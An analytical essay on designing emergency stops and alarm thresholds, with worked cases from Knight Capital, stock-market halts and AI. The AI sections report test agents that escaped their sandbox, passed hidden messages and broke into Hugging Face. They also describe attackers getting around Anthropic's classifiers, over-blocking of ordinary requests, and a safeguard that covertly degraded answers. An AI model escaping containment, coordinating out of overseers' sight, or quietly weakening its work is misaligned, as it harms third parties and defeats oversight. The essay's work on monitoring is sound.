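If harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 2 raised to the power *t*/10 units after *t* minutes. Stopping at 30 minutes instead of 60 leaves 8 units of harm instead of 64, so halving the response time cuts the harm to its square root. Every ten minutes the team saves, at any stage, halves the harm. It makes sense to start with the minutes that are easiest to save, which are often in the deciding stage, because people can agree beforehand what they will do.

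When harm keeps doubling, tolerating more of it adds very little time. A company that can bear 16 units has 40 minutes, and one that can bear 160 has only 33 minutes more. If harm accumulated at a constant rate, the same change would extend the time from two and a half hours to more than a day. Designers also have a strong reason to keep a margin because they may misjudge the rate of growth. If harm doubles every eight minutes and the designer assumed ten, a stop at one hour leaves about 181 units instead of 64.

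Harm eventually stops doubling, because a fraudster runs out of accounts to rob and a computer worm runs out of machines to infect. Once growth has flattened, an emergency stop prevents much less harm, though it may still be worthwhile.

When harm is sudden, a stop can prevent all of it before the moment of loss and none of it afterwards. For example, cutting the connection a minute after a thief has finished copying a file does nothing to protect that file. The only useful signals are precursors, the events that tend to come before the harm.

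### Matching the stop to the time

These quantities largely determine who or what should trigger the stop. Suppose an automatic limit on the invoice agent takes two seconds, and a stop that goes through the finance manager takes an hour. If the company keeps half the available time as margin, the manager can decide whenever there are more than two hours. Between four seconds and two hours, only the automatic limit is fast enough. With less than four seconds, neither is fast enough, and the company has to block the action in advance.

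Such a block would be necessary if the bank sent money instantly and could not recall it. The company would then lose £200,000 in one payment if it paid a forged invoice for that amount, and a limit triggered by the total paid would act too late. The company could instead hold every payment above £5,000 to a new account until the manager approved it. Honest new suppliers would wait longer for their money, so blocks suit actions that are rare and hard to undo.

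An automatic stop still depends on human judgement, because people set the limit beforehand and decide on the reset afterwards. When a pause does little harm, a company can combine the two kinds of stop, so that a program pauses the system at once and a person then has as long as they need to decide what to do. This works well for the invoice agent because a held invoice is only delayed. It works less well for a system that people depend on from minute to minute, such as the medical system in the emergency department.

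The hour allowed for the manager also has to be realistic. People sleep, go on holiday and disbelieve alarms, and they need time to understand a problem before they will shut down something valuable. In both of the following cases, expert staff acted too late to prevent harm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its trading software. Its trades made up roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

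Knight had loaded new code onto seven of the eight computers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old, defective function. When a customer's order triggered that function, the computer kept sending orders to the market even after the customer's order had been filled in full.

| Time in New York | What happened | What Knight's staff did |
|---|---|---|
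| From 27 July | The new code goes onto seven machines out of eight | Nobody checks the technician's work |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | The system sends staff 97 automatic emails containing an error message | Nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth machine starts sending orders without limit | Senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | 212 customer orders turn into 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares | Technical staff look for the cause while the system goes on trading |
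| During the search | More orders trigger the old function | Staff remove the new code from the seven good machines, which spreads the fault to them |

Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market. That was enough time for a person to find the fault, or to keep the system out of the market that morning. The emails came at about one a minute, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened, which seems fair. But anyone who read them would have had to guess that a cryptic message about a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 meant a disaster would begin at 9:30.

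After the opening, there were only seconds to act. Knight mistakenly bought or sold about $6.65 billion of shares, an average of $2.5 million a second. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, so at that rate the trades passed it within the first second. The limit didn't stop the orders because it wasn't connected to the machines sending them. The screen managers used to monitor the firm's positions didn't show the limits either, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

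That account also held other positions, and a $2 million stop might have tripped on ordinary days. Even a stop at $100 million in positions would have acted after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then. Knight already had an automatic stop elsewhere in the firm, which shut down one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit.

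Knight had no automatic stop, so its staff had to choose between disconnecting the system and repairing it. They tried to repair it while it ran, but they misdiagnosed the fault, and removing the new code made things worse. Disconnecting it required only knowing that something was badly wrong, and senior staff knew that from the opening. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting by mistake would have cost money, since this system alone handled at least one per cent of trading in US-listed shares, but it is unlikely to have cost close to the $10 million a minute that Knight lost by staying connected.

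A rule already required American brokers to set limits in advance and block any orders that exceeded them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took days, and the warnings had begun two months earlier. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for clues to how the test would score them. One of the models, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

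On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical account of the incident and its response. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and access to more than a thousand of the agents' records. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings, and of who saw them, therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI has said.

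| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to reach the internet during training, left notes for one another, and used a Hugging Face login that its owner had exposed | OpenAI missed the activity at Hugging Face |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
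| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service; they shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Started new runs of the hacking tests | OpenAI had allowed the tests to resume |
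| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet again and collected Hugging Face logins | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on the 13th |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing its source; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
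| 20 July | | The two companies compared evidence and traced the attack to OpenAI's agents |

The alert of 27 June came fourteen days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders investigated it and correctly identified its source. By any reasonable estimate, they had time to stop the test, but they decided not to. Hacking agents are expected to scan networks, so the activity looked like the test working, which makes the decision easier to understand. But the responders had also found agents using an internal service to pass messages and move around the network, and the test was not meant to allow either.

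Different people also knew different parts of the problem. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, while the responders in June saw the scanning. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. OpenAI then took the service offline on 5 July, which was close to the right stop, but it had a rebuilt version running early the next day. It fixed the faults it had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents found other faults, and from 8 July they set up a new message board.

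Some of the May activity became known only in September. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent the company's servers oddly formatted files from 13 May, according to The Straits Times. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network, though they found no sign of a breach at that point. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching it in May could have prevented the later attack. He may be right, but the June alert was a stronger warning and did not prevent the attack.

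#### How the attack grew

The attack grew unevenly rather than doubling at a steady rate. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents on the main message board three hours after the first message and 76 after six hours. By 13 July there were about 1,200, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Much of the growth came from OpenAI's test runs, which started more agents on 10 and 11 July. Someone watching the first six hours would have seen growth slow and might have concluded there was no hurry.

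Then, early on Saturday 11 July, an agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At 16:07 that day an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine, and within 13 hours agents had administrator-level control in several parts of the company's systems. The time available had fallen from days to hours.

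The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 11 July alone there were 7,677, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is more than five a minute, too many for anyone to review one at a time. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but the system did not raise their urgency or connect them.

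Hugging Face's staff also lost time to other companies' safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first gave its logs to leading commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready beforehand. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

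The attack stopped partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents ended at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but could not find out which. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first data left its servers.

#### The response of 19 July

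OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the source if other agents had not attacked its own network on Sunday 19 July. While investigating the alert from that attack, staff found files containing stolen Hugging Face logins. By then the Hugging Face attack had been over for six days and the FBI knew about it, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which draws on Reuters reporting. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

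On that Sunday, staff stopped the first test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43 according to OpenAI's timeline. By 15:59 the agents controlled one of the machines that their test environment ran on.

OpenAI has since decided that its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the people on call cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Under these rules, staff would have paused the 19 July tests by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

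The rule might have made more difference on 27 June, when staff asked whether they needed to stop the test and concluded that they did not. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alarm was false, but agents really were scanning the network. The change removes an open-ended argument from the deciding stage, but it also pauses some tests in which nothing is wrong.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI checked it against an incident whose outcome it already knew, and did not say how many harmless tests the same monitoring would flag. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in every episode of this incident for which the reports give times. It would have been too slow for Knight, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes, and harm that doubles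 every ten minutes grows 64-fold in an hour. To stop harm that fast, OpenAI would need the automatic shutdown to act without waiting for staff to answer.

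## Setting the trip point: false stops against late stops

OpenAI's new rule pauses a test when staff cannot show within half an hour that its alarm is false. How well the rule works will depend on how often false alarms occur, which OpenAI has not disclosed. With some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate the trip point at which the harm from false stops balances the harm from late ones.

### Whether to act on one alarm

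An alarm has sounded, and someone has to decide whether to stop the system. Let *p* be the chance that serious harm is coming. A stop is a mistake if no harm was coming, and that mistake costs *F*. Letting the system run is a mistake if harm was coming, and that mistake costs *L*, the loss a stop would have avoided, less whatever the stop itself costs. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and carrying on costs *p* × *L*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

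*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose halting the invoice agent for an afternoon costs £300 in staff time and late fees, and a real batch of forgeries would cost another £15,000 if the agent kept paying. The threshold for stopping is then a 300/15,300, or about 2 per cent, chance of fraud, so the finance manager should stop the agent even when 97 per cent sure that nothing is wrong. A manager who stops it whenever the chance of fraud is 5 per cent will be wrong 19 times out of 20 but will still save the company money on average, so a run of false stops is not in itself evidence of a badly set alarm.

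*L* shrinks while people wait. Once the thief has taken £12,000 of the £15,000, a stop can save only £3,000, and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. The evidence meanwhile gets stronger, but there may be little left to save by the time it is conclusive.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The rule needs *p*, the chance that harm is coming *given that the alarm has sounded*. People tend to confuse this with the alarm's accuracy. Consider an alarm that watches sessions with a chatbot, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. It catches 95 per cent of the dangerous sessions and sounds by mistake in only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. In ten million sessions, the results would be:

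| | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | about 10,000 |
| No alarm | 5 | about 9,990,000 |

Of the 10,095 or so alarms, 95 are real, so there are about 105 false alarms for each real one. Stopping every flagged session is therefore worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 105 times *F*. *L* could easily be that large for a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon, but it is not for one that might give a customer the wrong opening hours.

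A better catch rate hardly changes this. If the alarm caught every dangerous session, 1 per cent of alarms would be real instead of 0.9. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would raise the share to almost 9 per cent.

At the same trip point, the share of alarms that are real also changes as dangerous sessions become more or less common. If somebody publishes a trick for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards, and dangerous sessions rise to one in 1,000, nearly half of the alarms are real. A trip point that was too sensitive last week may therefore be about right this week.

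### Adding up weak evidence

Attacks often leave a trail of weak signs, none of which would justify a stop alone, so an alarm that judges each event separately can miss an attack. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for adding up such signs, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), to help factories notice when a machine began making more defective parts.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the company's invoices normally carry new bank details, and that the share rises to 8 per cent during an attack. CUSUM gives each invoice a score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability during an attack to its probability in normal times. An invoice with new details scores ln(0.08/0.02), or +1.39. An ordinary invoice scores ln(0.92/0.98), or −0.06. A program keeps a running total of the scores and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. Without that reset, months of honest invoices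 would build up a large negative balance, which the scores from an attack would have to cancel before the alarm could sound. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a level *h*, which is the trip point.

Five invoices in a row with new details would take the total to 6.9. In a real attack they arrive mixed with ordinary invoices, 22 of which cancel out one with new details, so the total rises more slowly and often falls back.

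The mean run between false alarms, *A*, is about *e*^*h* observations, and the detection delay is about *h*/*D* observations. *D* is the average score per observation once the attack has begun, and it measures how much information each observation carries. In this example, *D* is (0.08 × 1.39) − (0.92 × 0.06), or about 0.053. With *h* at 6.9, the formulas give one false alarm in 1,000 invoices and a delay of about 130 invoices. With *h* at 9.2, they give one in 10,000 and a delay of about 175. Raising *h* therefore cuts false alarms to a tenth but adds only about 45 invoices of delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of *A*.

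Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rare, no other method with the same run between false alarms has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. His work also shows that this run is at least *e*^*h*. In the invoice example the true run is at least thirty times longer than that, because the total spends most of its time at or near zero. A designer who can simulate the alarm on past records should do so instead of relying on the formula.

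The time budget limits *h*. The company had 30 minutes for detection when the bank released payments at five o'clock. If the agent handles four invoices a minute, it handles 120 in that time, so *h* can be at most 0.053 × 120, or about 6.3. If this produces too many false alarms, the company needs a signal with a higher *D*, perhaps one that combines several sensors. Doubling *D* halves the delay without adding false alarms.

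CUSUM also depends on a guess about what an attack looks like. In this example, the total tends to rise only when more than about 4.4 per cent of invoices carry new details, so a thief who keeps the share at 4 per cent will probably go unnoticed for a long time. The designer can tune the scores to detect a smaller change, but each invoice then provides less information, and the alarm is slower to catch larger attacks.

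### When harm grows during the delay

An alarm that goes longer between false alarms takes longer to detect real trouble, and harm can grow during that delay. The calculation therefore also needs *v*, the chance that trouble starts at any given observation; *H*, the harm when it starts; and *r*, the rate at which the harm grows with each observation.

False stops come once every *A* observations and cost *F* each, which is *F*/*A* per observation. Trouble that starts goes unstopped for about ln(*A*)/*D* observations. Over that time the harm grows from *H* to *H* × *e*^(*r* ln(*A*)/*D*), which simplifies to *H* × *A*^(*r*/*D*). Adding the two gives the cost per observation:

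*F*/*A* + *v* × *H* × *A*^(*r*/*D*)

The first term falls as *A* rises and the second grows. Calculus gives the value of *A* at which the sum is smallest:

best *A* = (*F* × *D* / (*v* × *H* × *r*))^(*D*/(*D* + *r*))

The table sets *F* to 1, so every cost is measured in false stops. Trouble starts once in a million observations (*v* = 0.000001) and does ten units of harm at first (*H* = 10). *D* is 0.05, close to its value for the invoices. The columns differ only in how fast the harm grows.

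| | Harm doubles every 69 observations (*r* = 0.01) | Harm doubles every 14 observations (*r* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Best run between false alarms, *A* | about 56,000 | about 316 |
| Trip point, *h* | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| Detection delay, in observations | about 219 | about 115 |
| Harm by the time of the stop | about 89 | about 3,160 |
| Cost per observation | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

When harm grows five times as fast, the company should accept about 180 times as many false stops. Even then, it detects an attack only twice as quickly, and each attack does 35 times more harm.

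Misjudging *r* greatly increases losses. If a designer expects slow growth and sets *A* at 56,000, but growth turns out to be fast, losses will be about 90 times as large as necessary. Setting *A* at 316 when growth is slow makes them about 30 times as large as necessary. Early growth can mislead, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. It is safer to plan for the fastest plausible growth.

These figures are illustrative approximations. The formula assumes that observations are independent, that trouble is equally likely to start at any time, that harm grows steadily without limit, and that a stop takes effect at once. If the stop instead takes effect 50 observations after it is triggered, harm in the fast case grows twelvefold during the delay, and the best *A* falls from 316 to about 90.

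Two other simplifications make the calculated trip point too high. First, false alarms are rarer than *e*^*h* suggests, so a low trip point causes fewer false stops than the formula predicts. Second, the formula uses the average delay, although a late detection adds much more harm than an early one saves. For a typical drifting signal, once *r* exceeds about a quarter of *D*, a few very late detections account for most of the average harm, which would be infinite without a ceiling on the harm. The fast case is well past that point. The figure of 316 is therefore best read as a sign that the alarm should be very sensitive, and perhaps that a company facing such fast growth should block the dangerous action in advance.

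### Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this trade-off publicly when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model.

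Many of these false stops were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which amounts to choosing a very low threshold for *p*.

The cost rule shows when such a choice is reasonable. Anthropic has not said how many sessions are dangerous, but suppose again that it is one in 100,000. If the classifiers trigger in 4 per cent of sessions, at most one intervention in 4,000 responds to a real danger. That is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 4,000 times *F*. If *F* is the loss to the user from a slightly worse answer by an older model, perhaps 50p, *L* only has to exceed £2,000. Serious help with a cyberattack could cost its victims far more than that.

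*F* was much higher for some people. At launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable answered it normally a day later. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Independent testers ran into the filters too, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from about 93 per cent to about 56. An average over all sessions doesn't show that a biologist may lose most of the product's usefulness.

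One of Fable's safeguards weakened its answers without telling the user when it detected work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, far less than the visible classifiers did, but it caused the most anger. The company apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden stops raise a question of honesty, and they are also hard to tune because users cannot report false stops they do not know about.

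#### What the classifiers catch

Anthropic has published more about late stops in cybersecurity than in biology. In ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Some of that delay probably reflects evidence building up. 10a Labs, an outside tester, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces of it had appeared.

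A catch rate applies only to the kind of attacker it was measured against, and real attackers will look for gaps. In those 410 attempts, the model was not trying to hide what it was doing. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. That attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way within a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks, but could not reliably get the model through a long attack in the time it had.

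Part of the classifiers' performance comes from screening in two stages. A fast check reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic explains that the first check can raise more false alarms without annoying anyone because it only escalates. In the earlier example, if a second check kept 90 per cent of the 95 real alarms and 1 per cent of the 10,000 false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The share of real alarms would rise from under 1 per cent to 46 per cent, but the system would miss about nine more dangerous sessions. This assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic when both look at the same conversation.

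#### Cutting false stops, and the missing number

Anthropic moved its trip points in both directions over the summer. The government had issued its June order after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but did not say by how much.

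On 7 August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results would now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model.

A company can get a reduction like that either by raising the trip point, which lets more dangerous requests through, or by training a classifier to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately, which doesn't necessarily let more through. Anthropic says it did the second, by rewriting the rules that define harmful content, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new data. But it says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, and its announcement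 doesn't report how much the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification.

The unpublished miss rate matters more than the published figure. If, for example, the change prevented 850,000 needless fallbacks that each cost a user 50p, it would save £425,000. If one missed case could contribute to an attack costing £1 billion, the expected loss would exceed that saving once the change added more than about one chance in 2,350 of letting such a case through. Anthropic may well have stayed under that limit, and it has reasons not to tell attackers how often they would succeed. An outside body could check the miss rate in confidence and publish only whether it had gone up.

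A company can also reduce false positives by changing what counts as one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cyber safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives than before. This is partly because the company now lets Fable 5.1, the model's successor, search for software flaws, though not write attacks that use them. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, so this may be a sensible decision, but it is a decision about *L* and is little evidence that the classifier has become more accurate. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the new model because its hacking abilities had improved, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on the less restricted Claude Opus 5.

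### A monitor that warns ahead

Anthropic's classifiers screen mainly for harmful content, but an agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. It might read a customer file, summarize it and email the summary outside the company with private details still in it. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor meant to predict such a violation some steps ahead.

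The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori ran agents based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated office and technical tasks, several times each, and counted how often an agent at one level moved to another on its next step. They used these frequencies to calculate the chance that an agent at a given level will reach "violated" within a set number of steps, such as five. The monitor acts when that chance passes a trip point. They treat the trip point as a policy choice and would set it lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

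In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent). Its warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised its catch rate to 58 per cent and its false alarm rate to 47 per cent.

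The result is less impressive than it looks, because the type of task alone was a strong predictor of violations. Across all 357 runs, agents committed a violation in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of safe runs. The monitor, which also has access to the type of task, performed about as well.

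The definition of a violation is crude as well. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, the rules count this as a leak even if the agent removed everything private first. The researchers acknowledge this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. The rule also means the monitor is partly predicting its own labels.

The study does give good reason to think that one trip point will not suit every task. An agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps on a communication task, but less than 5 per cent on a technical one. With *F* at £20 and *L* at £200, the threshold is 9 per cent, so a company should stop the agent doing the communication task and let the other continue, although their records put them at the same risk level.

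More than half of the test runs ended in a violation, a rate no working company would tolerate. If the rate in practice were one run in 1,000 and the monitor performed just as well, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, and stopping would be worthwhile only if *L* were about 125 times *F*. The lead time of 3.7 steps is also short. For an agent that takes a step every ten seconds, it is 37 seconds, which is plenty of time for an automatic pause but not enough for a person to read the alert and decide.

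### Alarms that people stop answering

All these calculations assume that somebody acts when the alarm sounds. Staff at Knight Capital did not act on 97 emails about a fault in its software, and people soon stop acting on alerts that come too often.

With 105 false alarms for each real one and five minutes to check each, staff spend almost nine hours finding one dangerous session. By then they will reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too, and they start to close alerts after a glance or turn the sound off. So *F* has to include some of the loss from later alarms that staff ignore because of this one.

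A less sensitive alarm can stop more attacks because staff are more likely to act on its alerts when fewer are false. This example uses invented but plausible figures for how staff respond. A sensitive setting catches 95 per cent of dangerous sessions, but staff have learned to ignore most alerts and act on only one in five, so it stops 19 per cent. A less sensitive setting catches 80 per cent and produces a tenth as many false alarms. Staff act on three in five of its alerts, so it stops 48 per cent.

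The number of alarms that staff can properly investigate therefore sets a minimum for *h*, and the time available for detection sets a maximum. Suppose the finance team can cope with one false alarm a week. At four invoices a minute over an eight-hour day, the agent handles about 9,600 invoices in a working week, for which the formula for *A* gives an *h* of 9.2. The 30 minutes available for detection allowed only 6.3. But the formula overstates the *h* needed here. At 6.3 the true run between false alarms is at least 16,000 invoices, or more than eight working days, so both conditions can hold. When no value of *h* meets both, the company needs a better signal, or a stop mild enough for a program to apply without asking anyone.

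An automatic stop will last only if false stops are rare enough for the people affected to tolerate. Users who are often blocked for no reason will look for ways around the stop or switch to a less careful competitor, and managers may order staff to turn it off.

### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the chance per session that a chatbot will help someone cause a pandemic, or how to quantify the harm. Critics can fairly say that for such dangers *F*/(*F* + *L*) makes a guess look like a calculation. A large enough *L* lowers the threshold almost to zero, so the rule leads to stopping at any sign of danger, while a small enough *v* leads to doing almost nothing.

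The rule is still useful when the numbers are rough, because often only a comparison is needed. Someone deciding whether to act on the chatbot alarm does not need to know *L*, only whether it is more than about 105 times *F*. Nearly everyone would agree that it is for help with a biological weapon and that it isn't for rude answers. In the harder cases between these, the calculation at least shows which estimate people disagree about.

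Errors in some of the guesses also matter fairly little. In the slow-growth case, suppose the designer believes that *v* lies somewhere between one in ten million and one in 100,000. Setting *A* at 56,000, the best value for one in a million, makes the expected loss at most 70 per cent higher than the best setting would, wherever in that range *v* falls. Tenfold errors in *F* or *H* have the same modest effect, because all three enter the formula only through the ratio *F*/(*v* × *H*). But a fivefold error in *r* raised the expected loss 30 to 90 times. Designers' effort is therefore better spent on estimating *r* and *D*, which they can do from tests, simulated attacks and near misses, without waiting for a catastrophe.

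These replies don't fully answer the objection. If estimates of *L* differ by a factor of a million, which is possible for the worst AI risks, the formula can justify almost any trip point, depending on which estimate the designer picks. A stop can also cause deaths, for example if it disables a hospital's systems, so a designer who counts remote catastrophes in *L* must count them in *F* as well. It helps to write the estimates down before an alarm sounds, when nobody yet has a particular stop to defend.

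Companies also get more feedback about false stops than about prevented attacks. Fable 5's users complained about false stops within hours, while any attack the classifiers prevented left almost no evidence. Companies that tune their alarms on this feedback will tend to raise their trip points over time, whether or not the danger has fallen. Stock exchanges have an easier task because they can study decades of trading halts, with prices recorded before and after each one.

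## What stock market trading halts show about trip points

American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 per cent of its value in one day. The exchanges have changed the trip points three times since, once after a halt was triggered too easily and once after a crash triggered none.

### How the American rules work

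The broadest trading halt stops all trading in American shares and share options. Its trip points are falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says that a fall of 7 or 13 per cent halts trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Each of the two lower levels can trip only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. On 4 April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the index closed 6 per cent down, one percentage point short of the first level.

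Each share also has its own stop. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), from the law firm Sidley Austin, explains that exchanges set a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The width depends on the type of security, its last closing price and the time of day, and for most large companies it is 5 per cent either way. Trades can't take place outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes.

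The two stops catch different kinds of fall. The band moves with the price, so a share that loses 1 per cent every five minutes all morning will never reach its edge. The market-wide stop measures from a fixed point, so it will catch a slow decline if it is broad enough. The invoice agent's hourly and weekly limits complement each other in much the same way.

During a halt, people can still place and cancel orders, but the exchange does not carry them out. It then restarts trading with an auction at a single price. Suppose owners want to sell 1,000 shares for £9 or more, and buyers have bid £10 for 400 shares and £9 for another 600. The auction sets the price at £9, and all 1,000 shares are sold. In ordinary trading, each sale takes the best bid available at that moment, so a burst of selling can drive the price far down before buyers willing to pay more have placed their bids.

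Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, have further limits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* by CME Group, which runs the main American futures exchange, S&P 500 futures cannot move more than 7 per cent overnight, and a move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour pauses trading for two minutes.

### From 250 points to 7 per cent

In the 1987 crash, trading partly stopped anyway as systems failed and buyers disappeared. The presidential commission that investigated the crash argued that a planned halt was better than one caused by chaos. The history of what followed comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and their self-regulator wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms.

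| Rules from | Trip points | Length of halt | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow falls 250 or 400 points (then 12 or 19 per cent) | One or two hours | The 1987 crash |
| 1996 | Unchanged | 30 or 60 minutes | Exchanges could match large orders faster |
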